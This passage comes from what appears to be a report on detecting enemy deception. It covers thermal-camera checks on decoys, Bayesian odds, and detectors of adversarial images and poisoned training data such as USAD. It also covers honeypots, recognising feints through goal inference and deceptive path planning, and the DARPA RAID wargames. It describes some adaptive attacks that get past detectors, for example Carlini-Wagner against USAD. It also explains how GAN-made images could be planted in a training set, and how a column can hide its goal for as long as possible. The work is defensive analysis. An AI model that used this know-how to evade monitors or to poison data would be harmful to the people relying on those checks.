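The left side is the posterior odds, the odds of manipulation after the defender has seen *x*. The first factor on the right is the prior odds. The second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often *x* occurs among manipulated inputs with how often it occurs among unmanipulated ones.

Suppose 30 percent of the unfamiliar vehicles that the alarm flags are decoys, so the prior odds of a decoy are 30/70, or about 0.43. A thermal camera finds no engine heat in 80 percent of decoys and in 5 percent of real vehicles, perhaps because those have been parked for hours. The likelihood ratio for missing heat is therefore 80/5, or 16. Multiplying the prior odds by 16 gives posterior odds of about 6.9, so the probability of a decoy rises from 30 to 87 percent. If the camera finds heat, the ratio is 20/95 and the probability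 falls to 8 percent.

The probability that a flagged vehicle is a decoy depends on what share of flagged vehicles are decoys, as well as on what the camera shows. Missing heat would mean a 46 percent chance of a decoy if that share were 5 percent, and a 94 percent chance if it were half. Defenders usually have to estimate the share from decoys that soldiers have already exposed, so the estimate will tend to leave out the ones that worked.

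### When the input alone cannot decide

If manipulated and new inputs produce the same features equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. An inflatable copy of a new launcher would have this effect if it matched the real one in every feature the sensor records. A better classifier or more training pictures would not help, so the defender needs a different measurement.

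Unsupervised classification makes the problem harder because nobody has labeled any examples as genuine or planted. Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019), in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, call detecting poisoning in this setting "extremely challenging, and possibly ill-posed". A good clustering algorithm should find every group in the data, including a planted one, and there may be no objective reason to suspect it. Standing well apart from the other groups is not a reliable sign of poisoning, since an analyst could equally take such a group as clearly genuine.

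If the defender has a reference batch of data known to be normal, a program can model its groups and check whether later data need an extra one. An extra group nearly always improves the fit a little, so the program accepts it only if the logarithm of the likelihood, a measure of fit, rises by more than a penalty. Under the Bayesian Information Criterion, a common rule, the penalty is (*k*/2) ln *n*, where *k* is the number of quantities needed to describe the group and *n* is the number of items. A group of radar pulses with two features might need five quantities: two averages, two spreads and its share of the pulses. With 1,000 pulses, the penalty would be about 17.

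This test can show that a group is new, but a newly deployed radar would pass it as easily as a false one. When there is no reference batch, Miller and colleagues recommend that a human analyst inspect the groups, perhaps using information from outside the data. That information could also distinguish a new radar from a false one.

With a supervised classifier, a program can check how close an input lies to the boundary between two categories. Images that attackers alter just enough to change the label tend to lie near such a boundary, but so do unfamiliar images. Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, measured how far an image's features must move before the classifier changes its label. This distance alone separated familiar from unfamiliar images with an average AUROC of 0.935 when CIFAR-10 was the familiar set and 0.97 when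 CIFAR-100 was. An input near a boundary could therefore easily be either new or manipulated. The method does help an analyst see why an input was flagged, because it finds a similar case that the classifier would have labeled differently.

Designers can also teach a classifier what attacks look like. Kallis (2023), in *Detecting and Defending Against Different Families of Adversarial Example Attacks*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, noted that most detectors of the time reliably recognized only a few known attacks, so an enemy could switch to another. Kallis added a "none of the above" category and trained it on images that combined several attacks. Ten published attacks succeeded 12 percent of the time on average against the best model and 77 percent against a comparison model. But these attacks altered pictures of known objects. The classifier might also put a real vehicle of a new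 type in "none of the above", so the category does not separate new inputs from manipulated ones.

### Testing images in batches

Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *USAD* that detecting a single attacked image is nearly as hard as classifying it correctly despite the attack, so they test images in batches. The defender keeps a reference set of clean images, 100 in most of their tests, and compares it with a batch of recent images, often 50. The comparison uses the features that the classifier computes just before its category scores.

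USAD combines two measures into one test. The first compares how widely the features are spread in the reference set and the new batch. The program gives each pair of images a similarity between 0 and 1, and the spread *V* is 1 minus the average similarity. The statistic is (*V*ᵣ − *V*ₙ)², where *V*ᵣ is the spread of the reference set and *V*ₙ that of the new batch. The second measure compares how stable the features are. The program adds slight random noise to each image 200 times, records how the features vary, and compares these patterns between the two sets.

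The program estimates how large a difference chance alone would produce by pooling the 150 images, repeatedly splitting them at random into sets of 100 and 50, and recalculating the statistic for each split. It flags the batch if the original value is higher than 95 percent of the recalculated values. If the new images come from the same source as the reference set, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 percent.

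The limit does not cover harmless changes in the data, so Zhou and colleagues tested one. Their classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, and they gave it batches from CIFAR-10.1, a separate collection of similar photographs. With the ordinary threshold, the stability measure flagged 7.8 percent of these batches and the spread measure 9.8 percent. They then raised each threshold until it flagged only 1 percent of them. The stability measure still detected 99.6 percent, and the spread measure 99.9 percent, of batches altered by PGD, a standard digital attack that works in many small steps.

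At that threshold, a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 100. If the defender thought before the flag that one batch in a hundred was under attack, the flag would raise the probability of an attack on that batch to about 50 percent.

This result is strong, but it covers only one known attack and one mild change of photographs. A new launcher may differ from the training data far more than CIFAR-10.1 differs from CIFAR-10, and it could change the spread of the features without any manipulation. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not specific to attacks. A defender would also need examples of the harmless change in advance to set the 1 percent threshold.

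The test also weakens when attacked images make up little of the batch. When 5 of 50 images were attacked, the combined test detected 65 percent of batches, even though the attack was allowed larger changes. In batches of 1,000 with the same 10 percent share, it detected 96 percent. At a 2 percent share, it never detected more than 11 percent, not much above its false-alarm rate.

If the share of attacked images halves, the defender needs about four times as much data, as measured by *nm*/(*n* + *m*), where *n* is the number of reference images and *m* the number of new ones. With 100 reference images, this quantity is 33 for a batch of 50 and only 91 for a batch of 1,000, and it can never exceed 100. The defender therefore has to enlarge the reference set as well as collect more new images.

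USAD had mixed results against adaptive attackers. When the PGD attacker also tried to keep the combined statistic low, USAD detected 82 percent of batches of 10 and every batch of 30 or more. Against an adaptive version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, another standard method, USAD detected only 45 percent of batches of 50. A recent detector that examines images one at a time detected none of the images from that attack.

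At the ordinary threshold, the stability measure alone flagged 41.5 percent of the Carlini and Wagner batches and 7.8 percent of the harmless CIFAR-10.1 batches. A flag is therefore about five times as likely under this attack as on harmless data of this kind. A defender who put the chance of this attack at 1 percent before the flag would raise it to about 5 percent afterward.

Zhou and colleagues tested their method on 65 attacked videos of people applying makeup or shooting arrows. This was their closest test to a drone's camera, which also records many frames of one object. The test compared 40 frames at a time and detected the attack in 81.5 percent of the videos, with no false alarms. But the attacker had changed the video files, and the study did not test painted, covered or imitation objects. The test also had clean clips of the same activity for comparison, which a defender looking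 at a new vehicle would lack.

### Signs the enemy can fake

The heat example assumed that the enemy goes on using the same decoys. If the enemy heats them so that only 20 percent lack heat, the probabilities change:

| | Mostly cold decoys | Mostly heated decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys without heat | 80% | 20% |
| Real vehicles without heat | 5% | 5% |
| Probability of a decoy if heat is missing | 87% | 63% |
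| Probability of a decoy if heat is present | 8% | 27% |

Missing heat is still evidence of a decoy, though weaker than before. Warm objects are the greater danger, because a defender who still relies on the old figures will believe that 8 percent of them are decoys when 27 percent are.

The defender might notice a change without learning what any of the vehicles were, because the share of flagged vehicles with no heat would fall from 27.5 percent to 9.5 percent. But the same drop would occur if the enemy kept its cold decoys and used far fewer of them, so that they made up 6 percent of flagged vehicles instead of 30 percent. In that case, only about 1 percent of the warm vehicles would be decoys. To find out which had happened, the defender would have to inspect some of the warm vehicles in another way.

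An enemy can also make real vehicles look like decoys. Suppose crews cover their engines so that half of the real vehicles show no heat, while the decoys stay cold. A vehicle that shows no heat then has only a 41 percent chance of being a decoy. A defender still using the old figure of 87 percent would leave real launchers alone.

Whether the enemy fakes a sign depends partly on the cost. Suppose the defender attacks whenever a vehicle is more likely to be real than a decoy, and each wasted weapon is worth $5,000 to the enemy. If a cold decoy draws an attack 20 percent of the time and a heated one 80 percent, the enemy should be willing to pay up to $3,000 for a heater. Making a decoy drive 20 kilometers overnight would cost much more, because it would need an engine, wheels or tracks, and a driver or remote controls, which would make it close to a real vehicle.

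Defenders should rely most on signs that are hard for the enemy to fake, such as movement, routine activity around an aircraft, or the small flaws that a radar's hardware leaves in its signal. They should also keep secret which signs they use, because even a sign that is easy to fake is useful until the enemy learns that defenders check it.

In digital attacks, the attacker's main risk is detection. Miller and colleagues describe a test on CIFAR-10 in which the attacker knew both the classifier and the detector. Small changes to an image often failed to alter its label, and large ones set off the detector. At the strength that worked best for the attacker, about 25 percent of the attacked images got past both. That rate is still high for a defender, but the test shows that strengthening an attack can make it less successful.

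A second sign adds the most information when it does not share a cause with the first. Suppose a drone also looks for wheel or track marks leading to the vehicle, and these are missing for 60 percent of decoys and 10 percent of real vehicles. Missing marks then have a likelihood ratio of 6. If the marks are independent of heat among both decoys and real vehicles, the defender can multiply the odds of 6.9 by 6, which gives a 98 percent probability of a decoy.

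But a real vehicle that has stood in the snow for a week may have neither heat nor visible tracks. If 90 percent of cold real vehicles also lack tracks, the ratio for the second sign is 60/90, and the probability falls from 87 to 82 percent. A defender who multiplied by 6 instead would count the effects of the long stop twice.

### Looking for things that do not fit

R. V. Jones, a physicist who worked in British scientific intelligence during the Second World War, became interested in deception partly through practical jokes. Jones concluded that such a joke works by creating an incongruity, and early experiments with telephone hoaxes led to what Jones's readers call the law of multiple sensors. Each additional sensor makes deception harder because the deceiver has one more thing to keep consistent. A caller who imitates a voice well can fool someone on the telephone, but would usually fail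 if the victim could also see the caller.

Barton Whaley, an American scholar of deception, built on Jones's work and suggested that computers could search for incongruities and alert analysts to suspicious patterns. He studied 46 kinds of detective and found that all but one used the same general procedures to detect deception. However, the more successful detections seemed to depend on intuitive methods, which are harder to program. Whaley also held that deception can in theory always be detected, but this is true only if the defender can measure a difference between the real object and the false one.

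Programs can do many simple checks of this kind. A tanker that reports two positions 60 nautical miles apart within an hour would have had to travel at at least 60 knots, which no tanker can do. A coastal radar may show empty water at a ship's reported position. An object that looks like a 40-ton tank but has left no ruts in soft ground may be an inflatable decoy.

Two sensors that measure different things make the best combination. The same paint may fool a second daylight camera, particularly if both cameras feed the same classifier. A thermal camera measures heat and radar measures reflected radio waves, so the enemy has to find a separate way to fool each.

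Unmanipulated data contain inconsistencies too, because clocks drift, sensors fail and operators type the wrong number. Suppose 20 percent of manipulated ship tracks fail a speed check, along with 2 percent of unmanipulated ones. The likelihood ratio is 10, but if only one track in a thousand is manipulated, a track that fails the check still has only about a 1 percent chance of being manipulated. An analyst who blames a sensor error will usually be right, which makes it tempting to stop checking.

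Records of where training data came from can expose manipulation that examining the data might miss. Miller and colleagues imagine an attacker who makes a few realistic pictures of one country's fighter aircraft, with small details changed so that the aircraft resemble another country's. The attacker then uses a generative adversarial network to produce many more and plants them in a training set, labeled as the first country's aircraft. Clustering and outlier detection might find nothing wrong, but a defender who records where each picture came from could still reject the whole collection because nobody can account for its origin.

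A feint by real troops may pass all these checks, and the defender would have to infer its purpose from movements over time.

### Comparing several explanations

Bayes' rule extends easily to more than two explanations, but only to those someone has thought of. In analysis of competing hypotheses, a method associated with the CIA analyst Richards Heuer, analysts list all the plausible explanations before they weigh the evidence. They then mark which evidence counts against each explanation and favor the one with the least against it. The table applies the method to an invented example of a flagged vehicle.

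| Evidence | New vehicle type | Known type in new conditions | Known type, repainted | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks unfamiliar to the camera | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Other trucks on the same road look normal | Fits | Against | Fits | Fits |
| Radar echo matches a known truck | Against | Fits | Fits | Fits if it copies that truck |
| Drove 20 kilometers overnight | Fits | Fits | Fits | Against |

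The repainted truck is the only explanation that no evidence contradicts. The unfamiliar appearance that set off the alarm fits all four explanations, so it doesn't help to choose between them. An analyst who had considered only "new vehicle" and "decoy" would have found evidence against both and might have concluded that the radar was wrong.

The table is also limited because it treats evidence as simply for or against and the rows as unrelated. Valtorta, Huhns and colleagues (2005) worked through the same problem with such a table and with a Bayesian network, which they present as a more general method. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows connect causes to effects and each effect has probabilities that depend on its causes. In the earlier example, "parked for a week" could be one cause of both the cold engine and the missing tracks, so the program would not count it twice.

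McNaught (2011), in *Detecting Deception Within a Probabilistic Modelling Framework*, found that counting negative evidence as well as positive observations improves performance. Negative evidence is the absence of a sign the defender looked for, such as heat. Its value depends on whether the sensor would have detected the sign if it had been there. In fog thick enough to hide about half of all heat signals, a thermal camera would find no heat in about 90 percent of decoys and 50 percent of real vehicles. Finding no heat would then mean a 44 percent chance of a decoy, compared with 87 percent without fog.

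Software can also help identify what to look for next. *Midway Revisited* (Stech and Elsässer, 2004) describes a partly automated process that generates hypotheses, builds a Bayesian network from them and calculates which observations would change the conclusion most. A deceiver must hide that evidence, and the other side must find it. The paper illustrates the process with the Battle of Midway in 1942, when American deception helped US carrier aircraft ambush and sink four Japanese carriers. An obvious thing for the Japanese navy to check would have been the location of the American carriers. The example shows how the process works, but it is weak evidence that the process would have succeeded, because the designers already knew the outcome of the battle when they chose the hypotheses.

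Stech and Elsässer's process also distinguishes deception in a single report or sensor from deception about the whole situation, and it indicates when analysts should consider further hypotheses. A likelihood ratio alone cannot show that further hypotheses are needed. If an observation has a probability of 1 in 1,000 for a decoy and 1 in 100,000 for a new vehicle, the ratio favors the decoy by 100 to 1. But neither explanation accounts for the observation well, and a third might be much better.

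The Mind Collection, a blog on reasoning, describes four sets of questions that analysts use to look for deception. They cover the enemy's motive, opportunity and means; its past practices; how easily it could manipulate the sources; and the quality of the evidence. Motive and past practices help set the prior odds of deception, while the ease of manipulating a source affects the likelihood ratio. A thermal image from the defender's own drone should usually count for more than a ship's report of its own position.

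A program accounts for deception only if it was designed to. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015) describes CADET, a program that planned US Army ground operations and estimated how the enemy would react. Military judges gave its plans an average grade of 4.2 out of 10, about the same as the 4.4 they gave to officers' plans. The grades did not reveal that CADET lacked any explicit reasoning about deception.

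### Provoking a reaction

A defender can also act and watch how the enemy responds, as Maurin did with the false radio call at Kotlyne. The best action is one that real and false objects respond to very differently. Suppose a flagged vehicle has a 30 percent probability of being a decoy. Decoys never move, while 10 percent of real vehicles drive away in an ordinary hour and 70 percent do so when a drone flies low overhead. If the vehicle stays still for an ordinary hour, the probability that it is a decoy rises only to 32 percent, but if it stays still under the drone, the probability rises to 59 percent.

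The clearest experiment on probing comes from computer security. In *Active Deception using Factored Interactive POMDPs to Recognize Cyber Attacker's Intent*, Shinde, Doshi and Setayeshfar (2020) studied a honeypot, a computer that defenders set up for intruders to break into. An intruder might want to steal private data, alter important data or establish a permanent presence. These aims are hard to tell apart from the computer's activity logs, because a search for weaknesses can look much like a search for files. The defender's program can place false files, reveal weaknesses or mislead the intruder about how much access they have.

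The program keeps a probability for each type of intruder and updates it after every step. It also models the intruder's beliefs, so that it can choose bait that is informative without arousing suspicion. The program detects with certainty when an intruder opens a false file. Repeated searches for data suggest that the intruder wants more than a permanent presence, and what the intruder then does with the data shows whether they are a thief or a saboteur.

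In 30 simulated trials, the intruder stayed for an average of 5.9 steps when the program chose its bait as it went along, 4.3 steps when the defender only watched, and 3.3 steps when the defender set out all the bait at once. The adaptive program often identified the intruder's aim with near certainty within six steps. The other defenders were less accurate, partly because the intruder left before they had learned enough.

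Setting out all the bait failed because the defender's false files contradicted one another. The simulated intruders expected a computer to hold either private data or data critical to its operation, so when they found both, they suspected deception and left.

Shinde and colleagues also ran the program on a real computer with working attack software. The program again kept intruders longer and recognized their aims better than the other approaches did, though its advantage was less clear than in simulation because the logs were noisier. The intruders were programs that followed fixed plans, and the defender had a model of each of the three types, whereas a human intruder might fit none of them.

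Probing becomes less useful when the enemy expects it. In the simulation, an intruder who thought there was a 10 percent chance of false files often left quickly. An army that recognized the drone's flight as a test could order its crews to stay still. If only 20 percent of real vehicles then moved, a vehicle that stayed put would have a 35 percent chance of being a decoy instead of 59 percent. But crews who stayed still would be easier to hit if the flight turned out to be an attack.

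## Recognizing a feint from movements over time

In a feint by real troops, both the vehicles and their movement can look familiar. The column advances along ordinary roads at ordinary speeds, as it would in a real attack, so a novelty alarm fitted to the tracks of earlier attacks would probably not sound. The classifier can also label every vehicle correctly. The mistake comes afterward, when someone infers from the movement where the enemy means to attack.

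Kott and Ownby treat recognizing an opponent's intent and discovering deception as separate problems. A program recognizes intent by finding the goal that best explains the enemy's movements. To discover deception, it must also consider that the enemy may have a different goal and be making the same movements to mislead.

### Inferring a goal from the length of a detour

Goal recognition means inferring what someone is trying to do from their actions so far. For movement, a common method assumes that people take short routes. For each possible goal, a program adds the length of the observed path to the shortest distance still to go, then subtracts the shortest distance from the start to that goal. The result is the detour, and the smaller it is, the more likely the goal.

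Suppose an enemy column starts at (0, 0) on a grid and moves one step at a time, north, south, east or west. It may attack objective A at (4, 6) or objective B at (−4, 6), each 10 steps from the start. After five steps, a drone sees it at (−2, 3). B is five more steps away, so the whole route to B would take 10 steps, a detour of 0. A is nine more steps away, so the whole route to A would take 14 steps, a detour of 4.

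To get probabilities, the program can give each goal a weight of exp(−0.5 × detour). The weight is 1 for B and about 0.135 for A. If the two goals were equally likely beforehand, the probability of B is 1/1.135, or 88 percent.

The figure of 0.5 reflects how strongly the defender expects the enemy to take short routes, and the result depends heavily on it. B's probability would be 60 percent with a figure of 0.1 and 98 percent with a figure of 1. Real columns go around minefields and broken bridges, so a defender would have to estimate this figure from earlier movements in similar terrain.

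In *Deceptive Path-Planning*, Masters and Sardina (2017) use a shorter calculation. They take the shortest distance from the current position to the goal and subtract the shortest distance from the start to the goal. This gives 9 − 10 = −1 for A and 5 − 10 = −5 for B. The difference is still 4, because the steps already taken add the same amount to both detours.

The probabilities therefore depend only on where the column started and where it is now. A program can calculate them for every position on the map before the enemy moves. But the method ignores the route in between. A column that nearly reached A, turned around and came back to (−2, 3) would get the same 88 percent for B as one that went there directly, although an analyst might find the first much more suspicious.

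### How long a column can hide its goal

Masters and Sardina call a step truthful if the real goal is more likely than every other goal at that step, and deceptive otherwise, including when the real goal is tied with another. If the column is really going to A, its position at (−2, 3) is deceptive. The last deceptive point is the final deceptive position on a path, after which the real goal stays the most likely until the column arrives.

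They also worked out how close to the real goal this point can be. Let *a* be the shortest distance from the start to the real goal, *b* the shortest distance from the start to the false goal, and *c* the shortest distance between the two goals. On the shortest route between the goals, at a distance *β* from the real one, the goals are equally likely when

*β* − *a* = (*c* − *β*) − *b*, so *β* = (*c* + *a* − *b*)/2.

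In the example, *β* is (8 + 10 − 10)/2, or 4. The column can get as far as (0, 6), four steps from A, before the defender's program rates A the likelier goal. That happens at the next step, (1, 6), when the column has only three steps to go. A reserve that the defender had sent to B would need eight steps to reach A, so at the same speed it would arrive five steps late.

The enemy can hide its goal this long without taking a longer route. If the column goes straight north to (0, 6) and then east, it reaches A in 10 steps, the fewest possible, and A and B stay tied for the first six. Going by way of (−2, 3) takes 14 steps, and going to B first takes 18. A defender who looks for detours would catch the second and third routes but not the first.

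Masters and Sardina tested several kinds of path on 50 problems from two video-game maps, adding three other possible goals to each problem. The shortest paths averaged 216 in length. Paths that stayed deceptive for as long as the map allowed averaged 249, or 15 percent more, while paths that went to a false goal first averaged 375.

The ordinary shortest paths were not designed to mislead, yet 78 percent of them did not favor the real goal a tenth of the way to the point beyond which no path can deceive. Halfway to that point, 40 percent still did not. A program's switch from favoring one goal to favoring another is therefore weak evidence of a feint, because honest movements often cause the same error.

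### Allowing for feints in the calculation

Masters and Sardina assume a naive observer, who does not expect deception. The 88 percent figure depends on the same assumption, because it was calculated as if an enemy going to A by way of (−2, 3) had merely chosen a poor route.

Suppose instead that an enemy aiming at A feints toward B 30 percent of the time, and that a feinting column is as likely to be at (−2, 3) as one really going to B. The weight for A is then 0.7 × 0.135 + 0.3 × 1, or about 0.395, and the probability of B falls to 1/1.395, or about 72 percent. It falls further if an enemy aiming at B may also feint toward A.

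| How often the enemy feints | Probability of B if only an enemy aiming at A feints | Probability of B if an enemy feints whichever goal it has |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 88% | 88% |
| 10% of the time | 82% | 80% |
| 30% | 72% | 65% |
| 50% | 64% | 50% |
| Always | 50% | 12% |

In the last column, the enemy does best by feinting half the time, because its movement then reveals nothing about its goal. If the defender knows that the enemy always feints, the movement reveals the goal as clearly as it would if the enemy never feinted.

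Defenders will rarely know the rate of feints well. Armies do not feint often enough to supply many examples, and victims' records tend to leave out the feints that worked, as they do with decoys. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) notes that classical goal recognition usually treats each episode separately and assumes nearly optimal behavior. The paper instead uses a neural network observer that can learn across repeated encounters.

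The calculation also assumes that the defender began with no preference, but the Iraqi commanders at the Wadi al-Batin had already ruled out an attack from the west. Allowing for feints helps little when a commander is nearly convinced beforehand. One who begins 75 percent sure of B would be 96 percent sure after seeing the column at (−2, 3), and still 88 percent sure after allowing for feints 30 percent of the time.

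Knowing that deception is possible does not solve the problem for people either. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) asked 69 people, who knew they might be deceived, to estimate where a simulated traveler was going. One deceptive program chose moves that kept several destinations plausible, and another mixed honest moves with irrational ones.

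Participants identified the real destination less reliably when the traveler was deceptive than when it was honest, though they improved as they saw more moves. The irrational program deceived people more but was less efficient at reaching its goal. An army that feints at random would face a similar trade-off, since the extra distance uses fuel and time.

### Watching for a change of target

A defender can also try to detect when a column stops heading for one target and turns toward another. *Target Prediction Under Deceptive Switching Strategies via Outlier-Robust Filtering* (Meng, Li and Ornik, 2025) presents a method that works when the sensor is noisy and sometimes gives wildly wrong positions. After each observation, the program updates the odds that the switch has already happened. It raises an alarm when the odds reach (1 − *a*)/*a*, where *a* is the false-alarm probability that the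 defender accepts. If *a* is 5 percent, the odds must reach 19 to 1.

Suppose that on the grid, a column heading for B takes 10 percent of its steps away from B, while one heading for A takes 60 percent of its steps away from B. At each step, a column heading for B has a 5 percent chance of switching to A. After five steps toward B, the probability that the column has switched is about 4 percent. If the next three steps all lead away from B, the probability rises to 37, 80 and then 96 percent, so the alarm sounds at the third. A defender who accepted only a 1 percent chance of a false alarm would have to wait for a fourth step away from B.

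The amount of warning depends on where the column turns. If it goes east from (−2, 3), the alarm sounds at (1, 3), six steps from A. If it first continues north to (−2, 6), those three steps also bring it closer to B and raise no suspicion. When it then turns east, the alarm sounds at (1, 6), only three steps from A.

Meng and colleagues also describe a rule called CUSUM, which adds up the evidence for a switch and does not need an estimate of how likely a switch is at each step. Both rules require the defender to know how the enemy would steer toward each target. The researchers tested their method in random simulations, where they could supply this knowledge, but a defender would have to infer it from earlier movements that may also have been deceptive.

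An alarm for deception may be useful even if it seldom sounds, because an enemy who fears detection may feint less boldly. In *Deception in Linear-Quadratic Control* (2026), a simulated deceiver chooses the strongest deception that keeps its chance of detection below a limit. The researchers explored intensities up to 0.1, but a limit of 2 percent held the deceiver to 0.04. A looser limit allowed stronger deception, but the deceiver then did its main task less efficiently. An alarm can deter a real enemy in this way only if the enemy believes that the defender can detect a feint.

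### Dividing a defense between two goals

A defender can act before deciding where the enemy is going. In *Deceptive Path Planning*, Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025) studied a game in which an attacker travels to one of two goals while the defender receives resources at a steady rate. The defender must permanently commit each unit of resources to one goal. The attacker knows which goal is real and wants that goal to receive as little as possible.

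The researchers proved that a simple rule is optimal for the defender. The defender picks the goal that seemed more likely at the start, or either one if they seemed equally likely. As the attacker moves, the defender gives that goal resources in proportion to how much closer the attacker gets to it than ever before, and gives the rest to the other goal.

Suppose the defender of the grid picks A and receives one unit per step. The column goes three steps north and two steps west to (−2, 3), then takes a shortest route to A. The first three steps bring it closer to A than it has been before, so A receives 3 units. The two steps west and the next two steps bring it no closer than it has already been, so B receives 4. Each of the last seven steps brings it closer to A than before, so A receives 7 more units and ends with 10. A would have received the same number if the defender had known the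 real goal from the beginning, so the enemy took four extra steps and gained nothing from the feint.

B is less well protected. A column headed for B can go straight north to (0, 6) and then turn west. Its first six steps look like progress toward A, so B receives only 4 of the 10 units. The guarantee covers only the goal the defender picked, so a defender who picks badly can still lose.

The attacker's best response is to choose at random between shortest and longer paths, in proportions that stop the defender from exploiting any pattern. This agrees with the table above, where an enemy who feints predictably reveals information to the defender.

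In this simplified game, the defender sees the attacker's position perfectly, knows both possible goals and receives resources in a steady stream. A real reserve may be a single brigade, which a commander cannot divide between A and B in proportion to the enemy's progress. The rule is more directly useful for resources that a defender can divide finely, such as artillery ammunition, mines or hours of drone surveillance.

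### When one force feints and another attacks

Most of this research follows one traveler with one real goal, but an army often feints with one force and attacks with another. A column heading for B may really be going there, with orders to make a limited attack while the main force goes to A. A goal recognizer would then identify the column's destination correctly but miss the army's main objective. Planning research has begun to include groups. *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) plans deceptive routes for several agents and can use a false goal that moves. It addresses the deceiver's problem, so a defender would still need a way to connect what separate units are doing.

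The defender can look behind the column for supporting forces, because a limited attack needs less support than a main one. Suppose a second column follows 80 percent of main attacks on B, but only 20 percent of movements toward B by an enemy aiming at A. If the defender looks for a second column and would certainly see one, Bayes' rule lowers the earlier 72 percent probability of a main attack on B to 39 percent when there is none and raises it to 91 percent when there is one.

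The enemy could send a second column as part of the feint, but those troops would then be unavailable for the main attack. *Kinetic and Cyber* (Kott, Buchler and Schaefer, 2015) notes that deception on a physical battlefield takes substantial planning and resources, unlike deception in computer networks. A defender should therefore give more weight to fuel, bridging equipment and reserves than to the direction of the leading vehicles. The defender needs working sensors to observe these signs, and Iraq mostly lacked them by the time of the main attack in 1991.

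### The RAID wargames

The most direct test of whether people and software can recognize feints comes from DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency. Its Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID) program ran from 2004 to 2008 and built software to anticipate an enemy's actions in urban combat. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) reports on two experiments from 2005.

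The battles took place in a simulated city. A friendly commander had five armored vehicles and 18 teams of four soldiers, against 20 teams of three insurgents. Five experienced wargamers (a commander and four operators) controlled the insurgents and could use any tactics. In a typical mission, the friendly force had to protect four buildings while the insurgents chose which to attack.

The organizers ran the games in pairs, with the same mission, starting positions and friendly commander in both games. The commander had the software's advice in one game and a four-person staff's advice in the other. The two games were several days apart, and their order varied. The organizers did not tell the opponents whether they faced the software or the staff, and in interviews afterward the opponents could not tell. The organizers discarded a few pairs in which the comparison had been compromised.

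Both sides had complete and accurate information about the location, strength and movement of every unit, as in chess, so the only deceptions to detect were feints and similar misdirection. The software looked for these partly by comparing what the insurgents would give up to carry out a deception with what they would gain if it worked.

The opponents attempted nine feints. The software identified four and the staff identified three. Ownby and Kott call the difference statistically insignificant, but find it encouraging that software could recognize such subtle behavior at all.

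There were too few feints to tell whether the software or the staff detected them better. If the software had the opportunity to detect all nine feints, a 95 percent interval for its detection rate runs from about 14 to 79 percent. If the true rates were 44 percent for the software and 33 percent for the staff, an experiment would need about 300 feints for each to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

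It is also unclear whether both had the same chances to detect feints. They advised the commander in separate games, so the nine feints may have been divided between them. If so, they missed only two in total, and each detected a much larger share than four or three out of nine suggests. Ownby and Kott also do not report the number of false alerts. Without that number, a detection rate means little, because a program that called every movement a feint would have detected all nine.

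The result shows that seeing every unit is not enough to recognize every feint. At least two feints went undetected even though nobody had to find a hidden vehicle or identify a disguised one. The result also shows that software could sometimes recognize a feint by skilled human opponents. It gives no evidence about errors in a learned classifier, because the simulation supplied every label and position correctly.

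The software predicted where the insurgents would go more accurately than the staff, whose predictions were off by twice the distance on average. Its effect on the battles was less clear. In the second experiment, the commander's average score over nine pairs was 75.5 with the software and 72.3 with the staff. Ownby and Kott put the statistical significance of that difference at 81 percent, short of the usual 95. Over both experiments, the software won 11 of 18 pairs, and chance alone would produce at least that many wins 24 percent of the time.

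The software's ability to recognize an enemy's emotions may also be a weakness. The organizers had assigned emotions to some insurgent teams, and the software recognized the emotions 10 to 15 minutes sooner than the staff did. In one game it identified a "cowardly" team beside the friendly force, so the commander kept advancing without reinforcing that side, and the team never attacked. An enemy who knew about this feature could have a strong unit act timidly until the commander had moved on.

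For the next phase, DARPA planned to remove complete information and focus on concealment and deception. Kott and Milks (2016), in *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*, describe wargames in which each side began with information about only 20 to 25 percent of the other's force. They measured how far from the insurgents' estimated positions one would have to search to find half of the actual insurgents. This distance was 76 meters or less for 60 percent of the software's estimates, and 115 meters or less for 60 percent of the staff's. It was 50 meters or less for 34 percent of the software's estimates and 10 percent of the staff's.

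This is good evidence that the software was better at locating hidden units, but Kott and Milks report no count of feints. They also acknowledge that their measure considers only the best half of an estimate. A program could therefore locate the feinting half of an army precisely, miss the main force and still get an excellent score.

The software was compared with a staff because the software's raw error depends heavily on how well the enemy deceives. The comparison makes sense, but it cannot reveal a feint that fools both. If both send the reserve to the same wrong building, the software appears to be as good as an experienced staff.

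### Clustering strategies in games

Computer games offer far more examples than staged wargames. In *AI techniques in Gaming for C2*, Sanchez Hernandez, Connolly and colleagues studied StarCraft II for the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. Players of the game build armies and see only the parts of the map near their own units. The researchers described 8,768 recorded games by eight features and used k-means to sort them into seven groups. They then watched samples from each group and named it, choosing names such as "Air" for players who concentrated on aircraft and "All-in" for those who attacked very early with almost no economic expansion.

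They next trained a supervised classifier to predict a player's group while a game was still in progress. Its accuracy was 30 percent in the first two minutes and 81 percent after ten minutes. Early on, players with different strategies produced similar buildings and units, so the classifier had little information to distinguish them. An enemy who feints benefits from the same delay, because the defender often has to act before the strategies diverge.

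These results used complete information about the opponent, which a real player would not have. The researchers built a second program to estimate what the opponent was hiding and fed its estimates to a simplified version of the classifier. The classifier's F1 score, averaged over the seven strategies, fell from 0.49 to 0.015, and it labeled every game "All-in", although that group contained only about 6 percent of the original games. Adjusting the estimates to look more like real data raised the score to only 0.065.

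The estimating program located bases and mines well, but had limited ability to tell where mobile forces were concentrated, which a defender facing a feint needs to know. The researchers expected that training the classifier on estimated data would help, but had not yet tried it.

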